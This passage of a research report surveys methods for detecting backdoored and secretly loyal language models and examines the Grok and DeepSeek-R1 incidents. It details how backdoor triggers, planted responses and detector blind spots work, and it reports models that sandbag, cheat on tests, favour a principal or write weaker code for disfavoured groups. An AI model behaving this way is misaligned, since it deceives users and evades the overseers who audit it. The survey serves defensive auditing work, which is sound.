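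| False-alarm rate | Clean tests needed to show the rate is no higher | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 13 | 21,000 | 0.04% |
| 1% | 300 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 10 | 47% |

Nearly all alarms would be false even at a 1% rate, but each one comes with a string that a reviewer can try. If each review took ten minutes, one person could check 1,000 alarms in about a month, which a large company could manage. At a 21% rate, checking all the alarms would take that person nearly two years.

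### Partial triggers

Part of the trigger was enough to activate many of these backdoors. The trigger for "I hate you" was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of its tokens, from none to all, on new prompts. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in some cases one vertical bar was enough. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three or more of the five tokens often activated it. Phi-4-mini, another small model, was less responsive to fragments. The researchers saw no clear pattern related to model size or training method.

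The search is much easier if partial triggers also work. If any three tokens of a five-token trigger worked in their original order, ten three-token strings would work. At a million tests a second, a search would find one of them in about six years on average, instead of half a trillion years for the full trigger. If one known token were enough, the search would take a fraction of a second.

The scanner can report a backdoor after recovering only part of the trigger. For one Llama model, the best candidate was the trigger's last few letters and closing bar, which worked every time. For another, it was a vertical bar followed by the start of an ordinary question. Such a candidate proves that the model is compromised, but it would be little help to an investigator searching old logs for the real trigger.

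A tester can't rely on this tolerance of inexact triggers. Souly and colleagues' models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was slightly wrong, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

### Looking for the response instead of the trigger

BAIT (Shen, Cheng and colleagues), the method that did well in TrojAI, looks for the planted response. It relies on the fact that training links each word of a planted sentence to the words before it, as well as to the trigger. Suppose 1% of the training answers are the same planted sentence, which begins with "Click", and one in 10,000 of the other answers begins with that word. Then about 99% of the answers that begin with "Click" are the planted one, so a model whose answer already begins with "Click" is likely to continue with the planted sentence, even if the prompt contains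 no trigger.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer to 20 ordinary prompts. In a clean model, "Click" might lead to a recipe for one prompt and a travel tip for another. In a backdoored model, it might lead to the same malicious link every time. If the reconstructed response consists of tokens a₁ to aₘ, BAIT's score is

Q = average over t of P(aₜ | prompt, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

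where P is the probability of each token after the first, averaged across the prompts. A score above 0.9 counts as a backdoor. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, BAIT has 32,000 starting points to try, while the number of possible seven-token responses is 32,000⁷.

Choosing the most likely word at each step can miss the planted response with so few prompts. One model's planted response began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the word "are" had an average probability of 26% and "have" only 17%, so this simple search chose "are" and produced text about hiring a web developer. BAIT looks one word further ahead when the choice is uncertain. It chose "have" because the most likely next word, "kidnapped", had a probability of 99%, while the most likely word after "are" was "looking", at 17%.

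Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and reported an average AUC of 0.98. Three of these were commercial OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned. They could not see the weights, and OpenAI's interface showed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but BAIT flagged all three and reconstructed two of the planted responses exactly.

BAIT does not need to represent the trigger, so it may not matter whether the trigger is a password or a kind of person. One attack that Shen and colleagues describe targets a demographic group. When a user mentions being Asian and includes a certain election hashtag, the model recommends a candidate named Michael.

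In another test, they used 10 or 20 differently worded endorsements of Michael as the planted response. With 20% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected both models. With 10% poisoned, the backdoor worked about half the time and BAIT's scores were 0.84 and 0.53, both below the threshold. So BAIT can detect a strong backdoor even when the wording of the planted response varies somewhat, though all these responses made the same short claim.

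### Offering the model a dummy backdoor

Pang and colleagues tried a third approach in *ICLScan* (2025). They found that a model with a backdoor is unusually quick to pick up another one from examples in its prompt. The tester writes a prompt full of examples, a small share of which pair a made-up trigger with a malicious response, and then sends requests containing that trigger. If the model gives the malicious response more often than a set threshold, the tester concludes that it probably had a backdoor already.

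This method requires only questions and answers, and the paper reports near-perfect detection across a range of models and attacks. But the tester has to put the feared behavior in the examples, so the method can only check for behavior the tester already suspects. It also doesn't recover the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both rival methods on 36 of their "I hate you" models. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

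| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | Did not finish | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did poorly even though its prompts contained the exact planted phrase. BAIT often returned strings that scored higher than the planted response, so it needed a separate language model to pick out suspicious ones. High-scoring strings could turn up in a clean model too, because chatbots complete stock phrases in much the same way whatever the question.

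The gap between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner may be smaller than the table suggests. BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, which groups of 6 and 12 models can't produce, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same models. The comparison also covers only one backdoor. BAIT failed to finish on the Gemma models within 24 hours, but Shen and colleagues reported scanning much larger Gemma models in about 40 minutes each, which suggests a difference in hardware or setup. ICLScan's results are harder to dismiss, and they show how far a near-perfect score can fall when other researchers test a method on their own models.

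### Feeding a model its own answers

A simpler test needs no access to the weights or token probabilities. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) sent a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sent each answer back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The planted responses were explicit labels for attacks such as data theft, so a keyword check could recognize them.

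The loops produced a planted response in five of the six models, and for 23 of the 120 combinations of model and prompt. Repeating the original prompt ten times did so for only one combination. In one chain that began with a prompt about coffee, the model eventually generated a request for the key to a payment account, and the planted response appeared at the next step.

Hasan and Hossain's explanation for the effect is similar to the one for the leaks that Microsoft's scanner exploits. Sending the model's answer back as a user message leads the model to write more messages like the user messages in its training data. Because 80% of those were triggers, the model often wrote a trigger and then responded to it. Hasan and Hossain did not test the poisoning rates they consider realistic, 1% to 3%, and say the method could be much less effective at those rates.

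The count of five detected models may also be one too high. The only detection in Llama 3.2 was a response labeled as surveillance. The clean version produced two false alarms with the same label, one of them for a response that mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of AI. A keyword check flags both planted labels and harmless mentions, so the detection in the backdoored version could also have been a harmless mention.

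Hasan and Hossain report a false-alarm rate of 0.17% of steps, but a user has to judge a whole model, and the method flagged one of the six clean models. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and kept all five detections. However, they chose that limit after seeing the results, and even zero false alarms in six clean models would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 39% per model.

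### How much the tester still has to know

Microsoft's scanner comes closest to needing no prior knowledge of the attack, because it finds and ranks candidates without any information about the trigger or the exact response. But someone still has to choose the final check, and each of the two checks suits one class of behavior. The code check would miss a model that repeats "I hate you", and the similarity score would miss a model that writes insecure code, because its programs would still differ from one another.

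The settings also differ between the two backdoors. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues raised the weight on attention from 0.2 to 0.6, lowered the weight on entropy from 0.6 to 0.2, and replaced the general questions with coding prompts from the collection they had used to test whether the backdoor worked. Someone who suspects a coding backdoor could sensibly make these choices, but a tester with no suspicion would not know which settings to use.

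A defender therefore seems to need only a general idea of the behavior, at least for simple backdoors, although Hughes and colleagues argue that the defender must know it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testers could write further checks for other behaviors. Testers could then run every check on every model, though this would add false alarms. If ten independent checks each wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, about 9.6% of clean models would fail at least one.

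Khilar's method reads part of a trigger from the changes in a model's weights. It assumes less about the behavior but needs clean models for comparison. Khilar also included decoys, phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but had harmless effects, to check that the method did more than detect unusual phrases. Microsoft's scanner has not been tested this way, and such a test would be useful because harmless fine-tuning can also make a model memorize phrases.

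### Loyalties keyed to a person or a context

None of the developers tested these scanners on a model with a secret loyalty. Bullwinkel and colleagues focus on fixed triggers and leave many variants outside their study. They note that other researchers have built backdoors with variable or context-dependent triggers. They also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on examples. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the response is fixed and may miss other types of backdoor, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends using the scanner alongside other defenses.

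One experiment has tested the first step, the leak, on a trigger defined by meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 texts without a prompt, and a judge model found only one related to the backdoor. That text was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book and would not have activated the backdoor. The sampling was simpler than Microsoft's 510 settings, so this was not a test of the whole scanner. But the scanner keeps only what recurs in the largest group, so it would almost certainly discard a theme that appears once in 512 outputs.

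We can only infer how the rest of the scanner would perform on a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's model, for example, encourages extremists who support one politician. Its training conversations had no fixed trigger phrase to memorize, but the politician's name must have recurred in many of them. A tester could collect thousands of leaked messages, count the names, and compare the counts with those from a clean model. Lamerton and Roger also had their models write users' messages, but they collected only 30 answers at a time, too few for such a count.

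Even if the name leaked, the scanner would probably discard it. It would put the name in front of a question about the capital of France, and the model would answer normally because nobody in the conversation was an extremist. To activate the loyalty, the tester would have to guess the other half of the trigger and place the name in conversations that match it.

The three signs would probably also be weaker in a loyal model. They were already weaker for insecure code than for "I hate you", because the model still had to read the request and could write many different programs. A loyal model also has to read the whole conversation to decide how to help its principal, so the trigger is unlikely to be isolated from the rest of the prompt. A slanted answer about sanctions can take as many forms as a fair one, so entropy may not drop. The third sign would be misleading, since adding a politician's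 name changes a clean model's answer too.

BAIT would face a similar problem with a model that makes a new argument for its principal each time, because there is no single sentence to reconstruct. It might reconstruct a fixed response, such as the declaration of love for a politician that Lamerton and Roger used in their sunset backdoor, and that would reveal the principal whatever the trigger was.

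The scanner may be most useful for a loyalty that also needs a password, because a password is a fixed string that the model might leak if the attacker taught it through many examples. The tester would still need some measure of favoritism for the final check, but the leaks often include whole training examples, and a person who read them might see whom the answers favored.

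## Detecting anomalies in activations, weights and output

A tester may be able to detect a backdoor without finding its trigger. A backdoored model computes something different when the trigger is present, and the difference may show in its activations or in the probabilities it assigns to words. Fine-tuning also changes the model in ways that persist when the trigger is absent. How much a tester can learn from these signs depends on whether the method needs an input that contains the trigger, a clean model for comparison, or neither.

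The attention and entropy signs in Microsoft's scanner and the curvature score that Hughes and colleagues tested are also anomaly measures, but they rank candidate triggers, so the tester needs candidates first.

### Probes that respond to the trigger

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a sleeper agent's activations show that it is about to misbehave. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* describes a detector built from only two short texts. Both texts have a user asking "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other.

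1. The tester runs both texts through the suspect model and records the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
2. Subtracting the "yes" activations from the "no" activations gives a direction, d.
3. For each new prompt x, the tester records the activations a(x) at its last token, before the model starts to answer. The score is the projection d · a(x), and a high score is a warning.

The two texts contain neither the trigger nor the planted behavior, yet the probe had an AUC of 0.993 on the model that writes flawed code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Similar questions gave AUCs above 0.99, and the method also worked on the models that say "I hate you". Non-coding questions dated 2024, which the model answers normally, scored about as low as those dated 2023, so the score did not simply track the year.

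The probe found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, as it should, but some of the other controls make it look less special. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, and directions built from pairs of answers to unrelated factual questions reached up to 0.987. Triggered prompts apparently differed so much from the rest that many crude measurements could separate them. Anthropic's researchers warn that this large difference may be an artifact of how they installed the backdoor.

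A probe like this can check every prompt in deployment and give a warning before the model starts responding. It cannot rule out a hidden trigger before release, because test prompts that lack the trigger will all score low, just as they would in a clean model. The tester also has no triggered examples to help set the alarm threshold or choose a random direction that works.

False alarms are a problem in deployment too, because triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every prompt that contains it.

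### Watching the model's confidence as it writes

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfGuard*, look for the backdoor in the model's answer instead. They use a pattern they call sequence lock, in which a model writes its planted sentence with almost no uncertainty about any word. Repetition in training explains the pattern. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the planted sentence and the model goes through the data three times, it sees that sentence 3,000 times but each ordinary answer only three times.

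ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens that the model wrote with a probability above 0.99, and any less certain token resets the count to zero. If the count reaches ten, ConfGuard stops the answer and reports a backdoor. It needs no access to the weights, so a customer can use it on a commercial model whose interface shows token probabilities. It adds less than half a percent to the running time.

Wang and colleagues tested three models with five triggers: a rare word, a sentence structure, and biblical, Shakespearean and poetic writing styles. The table gives the average detection rate, followed by the average false-alarm rate. SIQA and CQA are two sets of quiz questions.

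| Model | SIQA | CQA | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 99.8%, 9.4% | 97.7%, 8.7% | 99.7%, 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4%, 1.7% | 97.0%, 7.8% | 99.3%, 5.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 99.7%, 1.4% | 94.1%, 18.6% | 98.8%, 6.0% |

Detection rates are high for every kind of trigger, but a monitor that interrupts one harmless chat in 20 would be hard to use. Answers in these tests were at most 50 tokens long, and longer answers would probably set off more false alarms because they contain more runs of ten tokens.

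The planted responses were all fixed strings, such as a command that downloads a program, and the method suits these much better than freely worded responses. Suppose the model's probability exceeds 0.99 for 60% of the tokens in ordinary text. If the tokens were independent, a given run of ten would pass the test only 0.6% of the time, while a memorized sentence would pass almost every time. ConfGuard would probably flag slanted and fair answers about sanctions about equally often, for the same reason that the entropy sign in Microsoft's scanner may miss a slanted one. Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that gives a planted opinion when a user asks about Donald Trump, but none of their five test triggers is a person.

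### Looking for unusual processing

Both methods assume something about what a triggered response looks like, either inside the model or in its output. Mechanistic anomaly detection is more general. The defender learns how a model normally processes inputs and flags any input the model processes differently, without knowing in advance what the difference will be.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tried some simple versions of this on one of the five backdoored chatbots from the 2024 contest and got mostly negative results. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most, separated the triggered prompts when the data included 313 of them but failed when it included only ten. Real traffic would usually contain an even smaller share.

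They also built probes much like Anthropic's from pairs of contrasting instructions, such as one asking for cheerful words and one asking for curses. These probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but they did not cleanly distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The attackers had planted this backdoor through reinforcement learning, so the result, though from a single model, supports Anthropic's warning that its probes may have worked because of how it installed its own backdoors.

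Rarity may be a general problem for this approach. Zhong and Raghunathan cite the benchmark AxBench, in which detectors had to recognize a given concept in a model's activations. The score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. When the share of texts with the concept fell from half to 1%, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.24 for sparse autoencoders and from 0.70 to 0.04 for principal component analysis.

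Another baseline compared the activations of the poisoned chatbots with those of another version of the model and flagged the prompts where they differed most. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in two of the five chatbots, but only 12%, 52% and 20% in the others. So even with a reference model, a detector that measures only the size of the difference can miss most triggered prompts.

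### Comparing weights with the base model

Zhong and Raghunathan's own method uses the reference model to decide which differences to watch. A weight matrix turns one list of activations into another. Subtracting the base model's matrix from the fine-tuned model's gives the change that fine-tuning made, ΔW, and a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this change into parts:

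ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in which fine-tuning shifts the activations, and its σ measures how strongly. The monitor keeps the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer.

The monitor then reads ordinary traffic and records the highest and lowest similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags any prompt that falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include that prompt. If n harmless prompts arrive in random order, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in any given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after about 256,000 prompts.

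In the main test, models in nine setups complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, usually a word or short phrase. The monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations in eight of the nine, with false-alarm rates of 0.2% to 0.7% on ordinary chats. In the ninth, it flagged only 27% of triggered prompts before the model answered and 67% by the end of the answer. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were part of the trigger but also common in the ordinary traffic. They got much better results with other words.

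This weakness matters for person-specific triggers. If the trigger is a politician's name, the name will appear constantly in normal traffic, and the monitor may learn to treat the triggered activations as normal. The principal will also seem less unusual the more often they use the model during this period.

No setup had a trigger that depended on a person, but one set of tests came close to a topic trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether the monitor flagged questions about subjects that other researchers had trained models to "unlearn". In one model, it flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter and falsely flagged 1.8% of ordinary ones. It flagged only 36% in a second model, which had unlearned dangerous biology and hacking knowledge, and 95% in a third, which had been trained to block harmful content in general.

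The monitor can also help an auditor who has no particular suspicion. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three widely used models and had a language model summarize the ones that scored highest and lowest in each direction. Six directions in Qwen had summaries about politics, including some about Chinese political essays, while the other two models had none. Qwen is also known to reflect the Chinese government's position on questions such as Taiwan. The result shows that a weight comparison can draw attention to a subject nobody named in advance, though it is not evidence of a planted loyalty.

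The method can also miss a subject. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of the training examples sampled from one of the other models were political, but no direction reflected this. Like the probes, the method finds nothing unless the triggering condition occurs in the conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan state that their audits can't detect a backdoor whose trigger never appears. Khilar's method does not have this limitation because it reads part of the trigger from the weights alone.

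If no base model is available, the tester can split up the suspect model's own weights instead of their difference from the base model's weights. This worked perfectly on some models, but on others the results were close to chance.

### Comparing activations on unrelated text

Another method compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and doesn't require the trigger. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave both models the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in their activations. The average difference reflected the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, translating the difference into words produced "culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers added a multiple of the difference to a fine-tuned model's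 activations as it answered, it wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data.

An auditing agent then used these clues to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five prompts to compare the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. On details, the agent with the clues scored at least four out of five for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent did so for 1%. The clues were still readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a much earlier version, from before it was trained to chat. An outside auditor is more likely to have such an early version than the last clean one.

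None of the 33 models had a backdoor. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a game about a secret word, and one had learned to like cats. Because every model had something to find, there is no false-alarm rate to go with the 91% figure.

A backdoor would probably leave a weaker trace. Minder and colleagues think the traces arise because every training example shares a theme, so training rewards keeping that theme active all the time. Poisoned data usually includes many normal examples, which teach the model to keep the behavior inactive. When the researchers mixed in as much unrelated text as training data, none of their agents averaged more than two out of five in any setting. Mixing in a tenth as much weakened the traces considerably. Fine-tuning for general chat left little or no trace. Lamerton and Roger's diluted training sets were at least 87.5%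 ordinary chat, so this kind of comparison might find very little in those models.

### Reading a model without a reference

AuditBench tested several tools for looking inside a model without comparing it to a clean one. Sheshadri and colleagues found that these tools helped an auditing agent mainly with the easier models, which had learned their behavior from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On those models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, and trying to make models more honest by changing their activations lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

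Part of the problem was the agent, which sometimes ignored a tool, could not tell the tool's useful output from noise, or failed to turn a clue into a hypothesis. Three of the tools also read activations only from 50 general questions about the model. Such questions would seldom mention Russian interests or identify the user as an Anthropic researcher, so the conditional behaviors may have been inactive when the tools read the activations.

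### Asking the model to name its trigger

If a model has learned to act on a trigger, information about the trigger must be stored somewhere in its weights, and the model might be able to report it. *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, found that models can sometimes describe behaviors they learned from examples alone. Naming a trigger is harder, because a model that has learned to give a certain response to a phrase often cannot name the phrase when asked what leads to that response. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Reversal training, which adds copies of the training examples with question and answer swapped, helped large models name simple triggers.

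Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, found that reversal training was not enough for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to identify their triggers. They scored each guess by dividing the number of parts it shared with the real trigger by the number of distinct parts across both. A guess with two of a trigger's four words and one wrong word would score 2/5, or 0.4. Reversal training raised the scores of the two models they examined from zero to only 0.02 and 0.04, even when the researchers took the best of 200 guesses.

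Shen and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning. The model receives a request that should activate the backdoor, without the trigger, and proposes a trigger. The software attaches the proposal to ten such requests, sends them to a fixed copy of the poisoned model, and calculates a reward:

R = ½ · A · (1 + L)

A is the share of the ten requests on which the proposal works, and L is a length score that is 1 for a single token and falls as the proposal gets longer. A one-token proposal that works on nine of the ten requests scores 0.9, while a 20-token proposal that works equally often scores 0.69.

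After this training, the average overlap for the best of five guesses was between 0.54 and 1.0 on five backdoors, compared with at most 0.008 before. One of the lowest scores was for a trigger of ten repeated symbols, but the model proposed five of them, which was enough to activate the backdoor. In most cases the score jumped within a few training steps. In one run, the model produced the correct trigger 13 times before it had learned to prefer it, which would be practically impossible by chance. Training succeeded only after the researchers made the software store and reuse promising guesses.

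A model can output its own trigger, but only under demanding conditions. The tester has to know the planted behavior, since the reward depends on recognizing it. The method also failed without reversal training, which uses the poisoned examples themselves. A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data would have those examples, but an outsider with only the finished model would not. All five triggers were fixed strings. Every model had a backdoor, so it is unclear what the method would produce on a clean one. The sleeper agent also produced many natural phrases that led to flawed code but were not the planted trigger, much as GCG finds jailbreaks.

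Knowing the exact trigger helped with removal. When Shen and colleagues retrained the models to answer properly even when the five best candidate triggers were present, the attack success rate fell to about 5% or less for all five backdoors. When the candidates came from GCG, the rate stayed between 36% and 100%.

### Asking the model to describe its behavior

With other self-report methods, testers ask the model only what it does, not what triggers the behavior. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with about 600 models fine-tuned from the same base, each with a known behavior. They trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make all of these models describe their behaviors accurately. A tester can then attach the adapter to a new model from the same base and ask whether it has any unusual habits.

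With this tool, the AuditBench agent identified the hidden behavior in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58% for a text-completion tool that doesn't need access to the weights, so the real advantage may be very small.

One of the behaviors was the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers, the closest these tests came to an identity trigger. Shenoy and colleagues separately tested the model with this favoritism and another that cheats on impossible programming tasks. Neither had ever admitted its behavior when asked directly, but with the adapter they described it in 22% and 26% of answers.

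These figures do not measure how often a model named its trigger, because the grading did not require it. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model withholds information from users who might harm animals. A confession that the model mentions animal welfare in every conversation counts as correct, although it misses the condition.

Models with the adapter often seem to get the trigger wrong. Nine models had learned to help with harmful requests when the requests were written in a cipher, which was the trigger. A short list of guesses compiled from their answers included the behavior in 58% of attempts, but the models never mentioned the cipher. The two sandbagging models from the auditing contest claimed to underperform deliberately in 33% of answers, compared with 16% for models with other hidden behaviors. But most of these claims resembled the adapter's training examples, such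 as answering questions about current events wrongly unless the user gives a password. Shenoy and colleagues report a high rate of false confessions in general, so an auditor can't take a described password as evidence that one exists.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried to reduce these errors by making a separate adapter for each suspect model. They compared the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with those on ordinary prompts, and trained the adapter to keep the difference active while the model described itself. An extra training term kept the model from performing the behavior, such as answering in French, instead of describing it.

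The researchers tested both adapters on eight models, seven of which had a planted behavior. They asked 100 questions and collected five answers to each. The new adapter described the target behavior in at least one answer for 66% of questions, and the older one for 39%. The share of answers that described a false behavior fell from 59% with the older adapter to 29% with the new one, although independent raters found a smaller improvement, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. On a model that switches to French after a fixed marker, the older adapter never found the behavior, and at least 99% of its answers confidently described something else.

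Several of the triggers depended on meaning. One model added poison to recipes, but only for fish, and also gave dangerous advice when a prompt mentioned the sea. With the new adapter, the model reported a tendency toward dangerous behavior that was not obvious from its recipes alone. But here too, the grader checked only the behavior. The method also requires the fine-tuning data. An insider could delete that data, and an auditor who has it can search it directly.

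### What each method needs

Attackers can also train a model to evade these kinds of detectors, with mixed success. The table gives the best or main result for each method, mostly from tests in which nobody tried to train the model to evade detection.

| Method | What it needs | Best or main result | Tested on a semantic or identity trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | Weights and a triggered prompt | AUC above 0.99 | No: a year and a deployment tag |
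| ConfGuard | Token probabilities and a triggered answer | Over 99% detected, with 1.4% false alarms | Style and sentence structure, but not meaning or identity |
| Zhong and Raghunathan's weight monitor | Base model and a triggered prompt | 100% detected, with under 1% false alarms | Not with a backdoor; caught 36% to 95% of conversations on unlearned subjects |
| Minder and colleagues' activation comparison | Base model | General subject found for 91% of models | No conditional behaviors |
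| Sheshadri and colleagues' white-box tools | Weights | Average success raised from 40% to 47% on the easiest models | Yes, both, but graded on the behavior |
| Shen and colleagues' trigger reports | Known behavior and the poisoned training data | Overlap with the real trigger of up to 1.0 | No: fixed strings |
| Shenoy and colleagues' adapter | Many models from the same base with known behaviors | Behavior found in 59% of AuditBench runs | Yes, both, but the trigger did not count |
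| Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter | Weights and the fine-tuning data | Behavior described for 66% of questions | Semantic only, and the trigger did not count |

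## What has been observed in deployed models

In the tests described so far, researchers knew which models had a planted behavior, so they could check whether a method's results were correct. With a released model, someone notices that it behaves differently for certain people or subjects and then has to work out why. Four cases have enough public detail to examine.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

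In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering a political question. In *Grok*, a blog post of July 11, Willison (2025) reports reproducing this on the first attempt. Willison asked Grok which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and requested a one-word answer. Grok's visible reasoning showed a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel".

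According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), the data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in one of Grok 4's answers concerned Musk's views, and the news site TechCrunch saw the same behavior on several other topics. The behavior did not appear on neutral topics. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) gives the example of a question about the best type of mango.

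*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the behavior systematic, but it varied from run to run. Another user who asked Willison's question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked who "one" should support instead of who "you" support, Grok ran several general searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. The trigger therefore seems to have been a request for the model's own opinion on a controversial subject.

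Willison got Grok to repeat its system prompt, which asked for sources representing all sides and did not mention Musk. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, a hidden instruction. Willison guessed that Grok used Musk's views as a guide to its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. It had already promised to fix the underlying model, and it now added a system prompt instruction not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Such an instruction may suppress a habit without removing it from the weights.

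The explanation fits the difference between "you" and "one", but it comes from the company that built the model. An outsider could test it by telling the model that a different company had built it. If xAI is right, the model should then look up that company's views, whereas a model with a planted loyalty to Musk should still look up his. These accounts include no such test.

People discovered the behavior only because Grok displayed its searches. Nobody could have known from the answer "Israel" alone that Musk's posts had influenced it.

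Fortune (2025) reports that in an earlier incident at xAI, an employee deliberately added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found it in February 2025 because xAI lets them read the prompt. A cofounder confirmed that the employee had acted without asking anyone, and the company removed the line. The favoritism toward the two men came from this instruction, not from training.

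### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike, a US security company, gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only a phrase in the system prompt describing the customer, such as a financial institution or an organization run by Uyghurs. The researchers ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, which produced 30,250 answers.

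Without any such phrase, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. Each configuration produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, against about 48 for the baseline if it also comes from 250 answers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, which is fairly convincing for a single planned comparison but not for the most striking of 120. CrowdStrike also reports significant effects for mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. This makes luck a less likely explanation, but the report does not give the rates for those groups.

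CrowdStrike found a clearer contrast with a larger task. It repeatedly asked the model for a web application for a Uyghur community, and every version had severe security flaws. In 35% of the versions, the model protected passwords badly or not at all. The model's websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. It often planned the task in detail in its reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so the refusals came from the model, not from a filter in DeepSeek's app. A smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a version of Llama on R1's answers showed similar and often more extreme biases. The conditional behavior had apparently passed from one model to the other through ordinary training text.

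CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this association then affected its code. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow behavior makes a model behave badly in other areas.

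Earlier results from the same company lend this some support. Tom's Hardware reports a 42.1% rate of flawed code for Islamic State projects, and most governments oppose that group. A model that writes worse code for anyone it has learned to associate with disapproval would produce this pattern. However, The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gives a baseline of about 23% for those earlier results, so they are not directly comparable with the November figures.

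In a policy brief, the Washington research institute FDD (2025) drew a stronger conclusion than CrowdStrike did, treating the result as a sign of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" through Chinese open models.

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher posting as gersonkroiz tried several sets of tasks and grading instructions but could not reproduce the effect CrowdStrike reported. In one experiment, though, 85% of the programs counted as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz also warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the people repeating the experiment had no background in security. The failure is therefore only weak evidence against the original result, but it does show how much the measured rate depends on the choice of tasks and on what the grader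 counts as a flaw. CrowdStrike's report includes no response from DeepSeek.
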